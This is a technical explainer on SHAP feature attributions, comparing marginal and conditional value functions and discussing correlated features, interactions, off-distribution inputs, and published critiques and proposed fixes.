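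The marginal values still describe the model accurately, since raising x1 by 1 and leaving x2 alone raises the prediction by 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that the coefficient is a "clear, unambiguous measure of feature importance" in a linear model, although they acknowledge that this is debatable. They propose using its square, which gives the same order as marginal SHAP when the features are standardised. But x1 rarely changes alone in this data, so it would be wrong to read the marginal ranking as showing that income accounts for most of the differences between people's predictions.

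### Case 3: one factor in two columns

The third model is f = 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2 + x3. Here x1 and x2 could be two measurements of the same thing, such as a person's weight on two scales.

| Mean absolute SHAP value | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Conditional | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Both methods rank x3 first, although the factor that x1 and x2 share has a larger effect on the prediction. The methods split that factor's importance between x1 and x2, so each ranks below x3.

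x3 ranks first because the ranking has a separate entry for each column, not because of the independence assumption. Conditional SHAP doesn't make that assumption and gives nearly the same numbers, so switching to it still leaves x3 at the top. With equal coefficients, the transfer between x1 and x2 is 0.27·(x1 − x2), which is small because x1 and x2 are usually close. When they are equal, the two methods agree exactly.

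The order changes only if the analyst treats the two columns as a group. To score the group, the analyst has to add their SHAP values row by row before taking absolute values. Adding the columns' separate importance scores instead gives 0.96 here, close to the correct 0.93, but in Case 2 this gives 1.60 for a pair whose combined score is 0.36.

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley values don't solve the problem of correlated features, because the scores can be misleadingly small. In a related example, the outcome depends on one feature with coefficient β, and the data contains d identical columns of that feature. Each column scores β²/d, which approaches zero as d grows. Some researchers have presented it as an advantage of Shapley values that identical columns get positive scores. An alternative measure, which drops one feature at a time and records how much accuracy the model loses,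 would give two identical columns scores of zero, because dropping either one doesn't reduce accuracy.

Their measure divides population-wide prediction accuracy among features, so its values differ from mean absolute SHAP values, but SHAP rankings dilute credit in the same way. If a model spreads a factor equally over ten identical columns, each gets a tenth of the factor's importance. The most important factor in a dataset can therefore rank well down the list if the dataset has many versions of the same measurement.

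### How near-duplicate columns split the credit

Case 3 used equal coefficients for convenience. When two columns are nearly identical, many pairs of coefficients fit the data about equally well, and the training method determines which pair the model gets. The next table compares three models, with the correlation between x1 and x2 raised to 0.99. In all three, x3 has a coefficient of 1, so its importance is 0.80.

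| Coefficients of x1 and x2 | Marginal importance of x1 and x2 | Conditional importance of x1 and x2 | x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 and 0 | 0.96 and 0 | 0.49 and 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 2 and −0.8 | 1.60 and 0.64 | 0.51 and 0.47 | 0.97 |

The three models make almost the same predictions. Any two differ by at most 0.16 on average, while the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Yet the marginal ranking puts x1 below x3 for the first model and above it for the other two, and x1's importance more than triples from the first model to the third. The conditional importances hardly change between models, but both columns rank below x3 in all three.

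*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also notes that a linear model can split coefficients "somewhat arbitrarily" between correlated features. It suggests ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so favours an even split. Lasso tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the rest to zero, so its marginal rankings are likely to resemble the second row of the table.

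Chen and colleagues compared Lasso with Elastic Net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With Elastic Net, the fitted model spread its coefficients over correlated genes, so marginal SHAP spread credit over those genes too. Changing the training method therefore changed the ranking, even though the value function stayed the same.

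Near-duplicate features also affect models that aren't linear. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of an XGBoost loan model whose data contains both an applicant's age and a "life stage" of young, middle or older, which is fully determined by age. For a rejected applicant aged 35, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with a value of +0.23. Some of the rows used to calculate that value described a 35-year-old in the "older" group. When the researchers allowed only valid combinations, the value of life stage fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. They used every coalition and every background row in both calculations, so sampling error did not cause the change.

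### Recognising the cases from coefficients and correlations

An analyst with a linear model can check for all three cases without computing any SHAP values. The first step is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, so that features measured in different units are comparable. Call the results β1, β2 and so on. The second step is to find the strongly correlated pairs and calculate the joint size of each:

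J = √(β1² + β2² + 2ρ·β1·β2)

This is the standard deviation of the pair's combined contribution to the prediction. It is directly comparable to the size of β for any feature independent of the pair.

- **Case 1:** one of the two coefficients is zero or close to it. Conditional SHAP gives that feature about half the correlation times the other feature's β. Any independent feature with a smaller β will rank below it.
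- **Case 2:** the product ρ·β1·β2 is negative, and J is smaller than β1 or β2 in size. The marginal ranking puts the pair too high if another feature's β lies between J and the individual values. In the example, J is 0.45, the individual values are 1 and the β of x3 is 0.8.
- **Case 3:** the product ρ·β1·β2 is positive, so J is larger than either β. Both rankings can put the shared factor too low if another feature's β lies between the individual values and J. In the example, the individual values are 0.6, J is 1.17 and the β of x3 is 1.

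The signs of the coefficients are not enough on their own. Two positive coefficients on features with a correlation of −0.9 also belong to Case 2. Opposite effects are not always a problem either, because with equal and opposite coefficients, the pair's joint size falls below that of each feature only if the correlation is above 0.5.

For a larger group, J² is the sum of the squared βs plus 2ρ·βi·βj for every pair in the group. The same check works for logistic regression when the SHAP values are in log-odds, because the model is linear on that scale. If the features are far from normal, J is still the correct standard deviation, but mean absolute values are no longer exactly 0.80 times the standard deviation, so close rankings need a direct calculation. The check does not work for models with interactions, because no single coefficient describes a feature's effect in them.

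## What happens to interactions between features

SHAP values include the effects of interactions between features. In the fever and cough model, learning of either symptom alone raises the expected score by 20, but learning of both raises it by 60, so 20 of those points come from the interaction. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom gets 20 for its own effect and 10 as half of the interaction. The two values add up to 60, whereas they would add up to 40 if SHAP ignored the interaction. This contradicts some critics' claim that SHAP ignores interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), for example, write in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* that interactions are "not included" in SHAP or in two similar methods.

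The criticism is partly right, because a reader cannot tell from the value of 30 that 10 of those points depend on the other symptom.

### Models without interactions

A model is additive if its prediction is a sum of separate terms, one per feature: f = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … The terms can be curves or steps. The marginal formula for linear models then extends to:

φ_j = g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)]

As in the linear case, correlation between features doesn't affect the attributions. If one term is the square of a standard normal feature, a value of 2 gets an attribution of 4 − 1 = 3, however strongly that feature is correlated with the others.

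Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. Boosted trees with one split each are additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 88% when the log-odds start at 0, but only from 88% to 98% when they start at 2. The effect of one feature on the probability therefore depends on the values of the others.

### How SHAP divides a joint effect

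Any model can be written as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair of features, a term for each group of three, and so on. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, define these terms so that a marginal SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of every joint term it belongs to, such as half of each two-feature term and a third of each three-feature term. This holds even if the features are correlated. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) proves a similar equal split for independent features.

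A feature's SHAP value adds its main effect to its share of any interactions, so the two can cancel out and both be hidden. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. For the row x1 = 1, x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Yet at that value of x2, raising x1 by 1 lowers the prediction by 0.4.

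An importance ranking loses more information. Take two independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. One model returns their product and another returns their average. Knowing only one feature tells you nothing about the product model's prediction, while each feature has its own separate effect in the average model. But every SHAP value in both models is 0.5 or −0.5, so both rankings give each feature an importance of 0.5.

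Hiabu and colleagues found the same problem in data on bicycle rentals. Whether a day was a working day affected their model's predictions only through interactions, mainly because people rented at different hours on working days. The SHAP ranking showed it as a single bar, like any other feature. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each term before adding the terms, which prevents cancellation, though they say this measure still needs theoretical support.

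### A product of two correlated features

The choice of value function also affects how SHAP divides an interaction. Suppose f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. For the row x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0.5, because the mean product of two standardised features is their correlation.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
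| Expected prediction, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x1 known | 0 | 2 |
| Only x2 known | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of x1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of x2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both pairs of SHAP values add up to 1.5. In the marginal column, when one feature is known, the other still averages 0, so the expected product is 0. In the conditional column, x1 = 2 implies an expected x2 of 1, which is its actual value, so learning x2 afterwards does not change the expected product. Learning x2 first leaves the expected product at 0.5. Conditional SHAP therefore gives x2 a SHAP value of 0, although setting x2 to 0 would reduce the prediction from 2 to 0.

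For any row and any correlation ρ, marginal SHAP gives each feature a credit of (x1·x2 − ρ)/2. Conditional SHAP adds ρ(x1² − x2²)/2 to the credit for x1 and subtracts it from the credit for x2, so a positive correlation moves credit towards the feature with the more extreme value. For the row (1, 2) with ρ = 0.5, x2 gets all the credit. Across the population, the two features tie in importance under both methods, so comparing the rankings would not reveal how much the individual explanations differ.

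The marginal split is also easy to work out one background row at a time. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) derives it for a refused loan application and a single accepted one. If the background row is (a1, a2), x1's share of the product is (x1 − a1)(x2 + a2)/2. Averaging this over the population gives the 0.75 in the table. The derivation uses the model's predictions for (x1, a2) and (a1, x2), which combine values from different people.

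### Predictions for cases that cannot occur

If the features are dependent, some of these mixed rows will be off-distribution points. Such rows usually do less harm in an additive model than in one with interactions. Suppose a dataset contains 20-year-olds and people with 25 years of work experience, but nobody in both groups. An additive model has separate terms for age and experience, so its prediction for the impossible person is the sum of two terms that the data support, unless the columns are near-duplicates, in which case the data may not determine the separate terms. A model with an interaction also needs a value for the combination. Because no training or test row contains that combination, the value was not fitted to any example of it, and high test accuracy doesn't show that it is right.

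A small example shows how large the effect can be. A survey records whether people have children and whether the age of their youngest child is on file. Half the respondents are parents, and the two columns always agree. These models give every real respondent the same prediction:

| Has children | Child's age on file | Share of data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 0 | 0 |
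| Yes | Yes | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For a parent, marginal SHAP gives the two columns 0.5 and 0 under Model A, but 2.75 and −2.25 under Model B. Their importances over all respondents are 0.5 and 0 for Model A, and 2.75 and 2.25 for Model B. Both models' predictions for real respondents are within 0.5 of the average. Model B's large values come entirely from its prediction of 10 for parents with no child's age on file, a combination that no respondent has. Conditional SHAP gives each column 0.25 for a parent under both models, because it averages only over combinations that occur in the data.

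Hiabu and colleagues note that two models can agree wherever there are data and still have different marginal SHAP values. They don't think conditional SHAP values solve the problem, because these can be nonzero for a feature that has no effect on the model. In their view, an explanation of a model with correlated features has to show the interactions explicitly.

### SHAP interaction values

The library can show interactions between pairs of features. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values with a formula much like the one for SHAP values:

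Φ_ij = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other becomes known. The 2 in the denominator splits the result between two equal entries, Φ_ij and Φ_ji.

The output for each explained row is a square matrix. Its diagonal contains what is left of each SHAP value after subtracting the feature's interactions, which SHAP calls the "main effect". For the patient with both symptoms it looks like this:

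| | Fever | Cough | Row sum (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four entries add up to 60, the difference between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and colleagues used such matrices to separate the effect of blood pressure from its interaction with age in the mortality model described earlier. People with the same blood pressure had quite different SHAP values for it, and the interaction with age accounted for most of that variation.

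TreeExplainer computes these matrices with its `shap_interaction_values` method, which multiplies the running time of the tree algorithm by the number of features. With 20 features, the 400,000 steps per case in the earlier example become 8 million.

SHAP interaction values cover only pairs of features. Suppose a model returns the product of three independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. When all three equal 1, each feature's SHAP value is 1/3. In the matrix of interaction values, each off-diagonal entry is 1/4 and each diagonal entry is −1/6. A reader would interpret the diagonal entries as negative main effects, although no feature in this model has any effect alone.

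Interaction values also depend on the value function. The tree from the section on explainers returns 10 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For the row (1,1), the formula gives:

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Main effect of x2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction (both entries together) | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

All three columns add up to 5.5. The path-dependent figure is small even though the model has a strong interaction. The conditional figure is negative because the features are dependent, so learning one adds less information once the other is known. Conditional interaction values mix this overlap in the data with interaction in the model. They can be non-zero even for an additive model, for which marginal interaction values are always zero. In the product example, the marginal interaction totals 2.5 and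 the conditional interaction is 0.

The documentation doesn't list which `feature_perturbation` settings the method supports. A user who wants marginal interaction values can check whether each row of the matrix adds up to that feature's marginal SHAP value. If any row doesn't, the matrix does not come from the marginal value function.

### Studies of explanations without interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest on data about the Titanic's passengers. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction with Break Down, which adds the features in a single order. Second class lowered the boy's chance by 7 percentage points when class was added before age, and raised it by 48 points when class was added after age. SHAP gave +24 points to class, +41 to age and −9 to sex. The +24 alone does not show how heavily the effect of class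 depended on age.

Gosiewska and Biecek then looked for interactions in 5,600 explanations, 50 for each of four models on 28 datasets. They write that about 71% contained at least one, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. Of those 2,036, 205 came from boosted trees with one split each. They attribute those cases to correlations, but the models may also have been additive only in log-odds. The figures count how often their method found an interaction and don't measure how much the interactions distorted SHAP rankings.

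Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, did try to measure the distortion. They generated 1,000 rows with four normally distributed features and trained random forests on two outcomes:

- 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 + x4, which has no interaction
- 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3·x4, which has one

Each test had two versions, one with independent features and one with x1 and x2 perfectly correlated. Several methods were scored on accuracy, meaning how closely their importances matched Shapley values calculated from the formulas. The interaction reduced accuracy more than the correlation did. SHAP-Dep, a method designed for dependent features, was less accurate than ordinary SHAP when there was an interaction.

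This study has two limits. Its benchmark consisted of Shapley values, so a poor score can't show that Shapley values themselves leave interactions out. Also, the correlated features (x1 and x2) were not the ones that interacted (x3 and x4), so the study didn't test the case in which off-distribution points cause the most error.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also found that the errors of every method tested grew with the number of interactions and the number of features in each. SHAP was the most accurate, often by several orders of magnitude. SHAPR, which estimates conditional values, handled interactions much less well. Both studies suggest that switching to an estimator built for dependent features does not solve the problem of interactions.

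### The argument in *Communications of the ACM*

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in that magazine, argues that SHAP can give importance to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Its example is a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will do. The tree predicts 1 for all honours students. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else.

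The article explains the prediction for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Honours status guarantees it alone, so the other two features are irrelevant. A second tree is identical except that the 4 and 7 become 2 and 3. The SHAP values are:

| Feature | Relevant? | First tree | Second tree |
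|---|---|---|---|
| Honours status | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | No | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | No | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first tree, the only relevant feature gets an importance of zero. That feature ranks first in the second tree, although the trees differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not in the honours programme.

The article also reports a check of every non-constant true-or-false function of four true-or-false features. More than 99% of these functions had the most common of the problems the article defines. None had the complete reversal seen in the first tree, where every relevant feature has a value of zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

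The article treats all combinations of feature values as equally likely, which makes the features independent. Marginal and conditional SHAP would therefore give the same numbers in the table, so these results are not evidence against the independence assumption.

An interaction combined with averaging can give a feature a score of 0 even though it affects the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a two-feature model. The model returns 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. For the row (1,1), learning x1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel when averaged, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 0.25. The paper reports similar results for continuous models.

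One reply is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. Relevance concerns which features guarantee a prediction, while SHAP divides the prediction's distance from the average among the features. In the first college tree, the average is 1.42 activities but the expected number for a science student is only 0.5, so field of study gets a negative value. This reply justifies the calculation, but not the common reading of a zero as "no contribution", because a SHAP value of zero can also mean that a feature's effects cancelled out. The article attributes that reading to earlier work on Shapley explanations.

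Another possible defence is that the sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature pushes towards or away from the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a preprint version of the argument, rejects this because an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence based on SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper, and answer that popularity does not establish rigour.

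The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley values but redefining the scores. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Honours status then gets 1 in both college trees and the other features get 0. However, the scores no longer reflect the size of a change. For a classifier, a change from 1 activity to 0 counts the same as a change from 1 to 7.

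Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on 11 datasets, using 50 predictions from each, or 20 for a set of handwritten digits. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for the iris data to 0 for the digits. The two definitions can therefore produce very different rankings, but these scores don't show which definition a user should prefer.

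Their examples concern single predictions, but an importance ranking can look more reasonable. In the two-feature model, averaging absolute SHAP values over the four equally likely rows gives 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Ranking x2 first is easy to defend, because changing x2 moves the prediction by 2 in half of the rows, while changing x1 never moves it by more than 1.5.

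## Deciding whether the marginal or the conditional answer is wanted

Marginal SHAP measures how the prediction changes when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone, while conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns a feature's value. These quantities differ when features are related. Sarpong and Commey write that the question of which of two such explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which properties one prefers. Many researchers have nevertheless argued that one of the two is correct.

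### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a property of a person and the number that a computer receives. For example, a loan model might take an applicant's income and rent. The two are related, perhaps because both depend on where the applicant lives, but they are separate inputs to the model, so typing a higher income into the form leaves the rent field unchanged. The marginal value function therefore calculates the effect of setting the income by averaging the predictions over the usual distribution of rents. If you instead observe that an applicant has a high income, you would also expect a higher rent, so the change in the expected prediction mixes the effects of both inputs.

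On this view, breaking the link between the features is correct, not an approximation. It relies on only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output, so the analyst doesn't have to know how income and rent affect each other. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the SHAP software computed the right quantity, although the 2017 paper defined the wrong one. They warn against changing the library to estimate the conditional average more accurately.

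They also tested both methods on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one test they picked four of the 561 columns in a smartphone motion dataset, fitted a linear model that predicted one column from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal SHAP came closer to the true contributions. But this definition of a true contribution is the marginal formula, so the tests can't show which quantity a user should want.

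### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal average includes predictions for combinations of feature values that don't occur, and that the explanation of a real case should rest on realistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that marginal SHAP can hide bias. If a person's sex can be worked out from the other columns, a developer could replace every use of the sex column with that calculation. The new model would make the same predictions for everyone, with the same bias, but marginal SHAP would give sex a value of zero. Conditional SHAP would give both models the same explanation, because it uses only predictions for cases that occur.

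They tried this on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census, using a neural network that predicted from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, with a penalty for any change in its output when the recorded sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the original on more than 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

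Supporters of marginal SHAP could accept all of these results, since switching the recorded sex doesn't affect the new network. The 98.5% agreement may have arisen because the network learned to infer sex from other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, or because sex decided few predictions in the first place. A marginal value of zero is therefore no evidence that predictions are unrelated to sex. A nonzero conditional value doesn't prove that the network infers sex either, because it gives sex some credit for the effect of any related column, such as working hours.

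Frye and colleagues' experiment on outliers is harder to dismiss because the right answer doesn't come from either formula. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the row's hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. A tree-based detector classified every row correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. The marginal method combines values from rows with different hidden values, so many of the rows it feeds to the detector are outliers.

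They also showed that conditional values can reveal how the information in the data is divided among the features. For an ideal model, the conditional value function equals the best prediction that anyone could make from the known features alone. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and then 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the ten. Shapley values computed from the separate forests' accuracies agreed with the single forest's conditional values. The library's path-dependent values stayed closer to the marginal ones. The values in this comparison are shares of accuracy, so they need not match a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value.

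### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data" depends on the application.

In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen et al. illustrate marginal SHAP with a logistic regression that predicts default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set them to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal rather than conditional values. This result is guaranteed for a logistic regression, because setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal SHAP value from the log-odds, so no other order could lower them faster. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

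The example used for conditional SHAP was the simulated leukaemia study described earlier, which aimed to find the genes behind the drug response. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes at every position in the list than the marginal ranking, which gives zero to any gene that Lasso has dropped. When the researchers replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

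Calling conditional SHAP "true to the data" overstates what it does if the model is poor. It still explains the model's predictions, and Frye and colleagues' result about information in the data applies only as the model approaches the ideal one.

### Many Shapley values, with different properties

Supporters of SHAP often cite the proof that Shapley's formula is unique. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this result is meaningless because the formula can be applied to a model in many ways. Besides the marginal and conditional versions, they study Baseline Shapley, which takes all absent values from one chosen row. Marginal SHAP averages Baseline Shapley over the background rows. The table compares the three versions on properties that Sundararajan and Najmi discuss, and its last row covers the property that Frye and colleagues emphasise.

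| Property | Conditional | Marginal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that the model ignores gets zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| If raising a feature never lowers the prediction, raising it never lowers its SHAP value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features with equal values and equal roles in the model get equal credit | Only if their distributions also match | Only if their distributions also match | Yes, if their baseline values are equal |
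| Changing a feature's units has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that agree on every possible real case get the same values | Yes | No | No |

The second property is easy to overlook. In one of their examples, the rows (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common and the model returns 100·x + y. When x stays at 1 and y rises from 0 to 1, the marginal SHAP value of y rises from −0.67 to 0.33, but its conditional value falls from 16.1 to −7.9. In this data, y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected prediction. A reader of the conditional values could conclude that increasing y lowers the model's output, when it actually raises it.

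Janzing and colleagues don't regard the third row as a fault. Suppose a model adds two features, and both equal 2 in the case being explained. One feature is nearly always 2, while the other is usually 1. The prediction is above average mainly because of the feature that is usually 1, so that feature should get more credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the values for each. In their example, y gets 22.5 in a model that uses only y and 0 in a model that uses only x, but 13.25 in the sum of the two models. The totals differ because they leave the unused feature out of each separate calculation. If both features are included in every calculation, y gets 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25. The example therefore shows that conditional values depend on which features the analyst includes.

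In continuous data, a case may share no value with any other row, and a conditional average over exact matches then gives all features equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a Lasso model that used three of ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical conditional values. Analysts avoid this by averaging over similar rows, but the SHAP values then depend on how similar the rows must be.

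### The objection to both

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional values "a catch-22". Marginal values depend on predictions for artificial, off-distribution rows, and a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but not on those rows. Conditional values require a model of how the features are related, and adding a redundant column changes them.

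In the fever and cough model, each symptom has an importance of 20. If the data also includes a copy of the cough column that the model ignores, conditional SHAP gives 20 to fever and 10 each to cough and its copy, although the model and the patients are the same. For a patient with both symptoms, fever's value rises from 30 to 33.3, and the two cough columns share the other 26.7. Marginal SHAP would give the copy zero and leave the other values unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits, because auditors who include different columns will get different results if a harmless-looking column duplicates a sensitive one.

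#### Repairs that need causal knowledge

One proposed fix, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the cough column is the source of its copy, the copy gets zero. Kumar and colleagues write that the other values also return to what they were before the copy was added. But if the three permitted orders count equally, fever stays at 33.3 and cough gets 26.7.

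The repair can also move credit away from the feature that a model uses. Recall the model that returns x1 and ignores x2, where the two are always equal. For the row in which both are 1, the conditional result depends on the assumed cause:

- If x1 causes x2, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0.
- If x2 causes x1, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1/2.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values for explaining predictions from genes. It says that restricting the orders does not change marginal SHAP values. This holds for models without interactions, but in the fever and cough model the order affects the values even though the symptoms are independent.

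Another fix treats setting a feature as a change in the real world, so the features it affects change too. Taufiq and colleagues attribute this approach to Heskes and colleagues. In the same example, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. The data would look the same in every case, so the analyst must know from another source which case applies.

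In response to Kumar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that each value function is meaningful in the right context. Another answer is Janzing and colleagues' argument that a question about a program's inputs needs no causal model of the world. Even with these answers, marginal values still depend on artificial rows. Kumar and colleagues' objection rules out SHAP as an all-purpose measure of importance, but they allow its use in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

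### Compromises that leave out implausible rows

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in absent features as marginal SHAP does, but it averages only over the resulting rows that fall in a region of plausible data, Z:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) | (x_S, X_A) is in Z ]

The absent values X_A still come from their overall distribution, unlike in conditional SHAP. In practice, a second model classifies each mixed row as plausible or implausible.

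On the simulated model described earlier, conditional SHAP often ranked the unused feature first, marginal SHAP never did, and ManifoldShap did in 4% of rows. The researchers then changed the model's predictions only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal SHAP ranked the wrong feature higher in more than half of the rows, and ManifoldShap did in about 10%. In the test on Florida defendants, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked a decoy column first.

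A larger region brings ManifoldShap's values closer to those of marginal SHAP, while a smaller one protects better against manipulation but can give credit to features the model doesn't use. When features determine each other exactly, ManifoldShap differs little from conditional SHAP. For example, if x1 always equals x2, only two combinations are plausible, and both methods give the ignored feature 1/4.

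Changing the model at points that never occur does not affect conditional SHAP values, but Taufiq and colleagues prove that changing it in a region with even a small probability can alter them without limit.

An alternative called Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies each prediction by the probability density of its row. This gives rare rows little weight, but the attributions then describe the product rather than the model. Taufiq and colleagues give the example of a model that returns exp(x1²/2), where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features. Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the only feature the model uses gets an attribution of zero.

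### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ on whether the marginal or the conditional version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the conditional version "has become standard". Gnasso notes that much recent methodological work has adopted the marginal version because of its causal interpretation, but argues for conditional importance and develops statistical inference for it.

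*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that theoretical criteria for choosing a value function have appeared only recently, and it favours a newer family of value functions. Geometrically, a conditional average is an orthogonal projection onto the functions of the known features. The newer value functions use oblique projections, with an angle that depends on how the features are related.

The meanings of "marginal" and "conditional" also vary between papers. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), "marginal importance" is the accuracy a feature adds to a model with no features, and "conditional importance" is the accuracy it adds to a model that already has all the others. Neither is a SHAP value in the sense used here. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs a fairness check on US income data with both the marginal and the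 conditional value functions and reports the relative difference, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

### Matching the value function to the task

Debugging usually calls for marginal SHAP, because a developer wants to know which columns the model uses. If the model uses a patient's record number, for example, SHAP should attribute the effect to that column and not to related ones. In an audit, marginal SHAP can reveal direct use of a sensitive attribute, while conditional SHAP can reveal that predictions vary with an attribute that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

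Feature selection is a different problem, because the value of a column depends on which others remain. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once X3 is known, the other two add nothing. If X1 has variance 1 and each later step adds independent noise with variance 1, the features can explain 3 units of the outcome's variance, which Shapley's formula divides into 1/3 for X1, 5/6 for X2 and 11/6 for X3. Keeping every feature with a positive share would therefore keep two redundant columns. *MinShap* adds that even a ranking by Shapley value can't recover the best subset in general. Marginal SHAP would give X1 and X2 zero if the model had learned to use only X3, but when columns are near-duplicates, the training method may determine which one is ranked as important.

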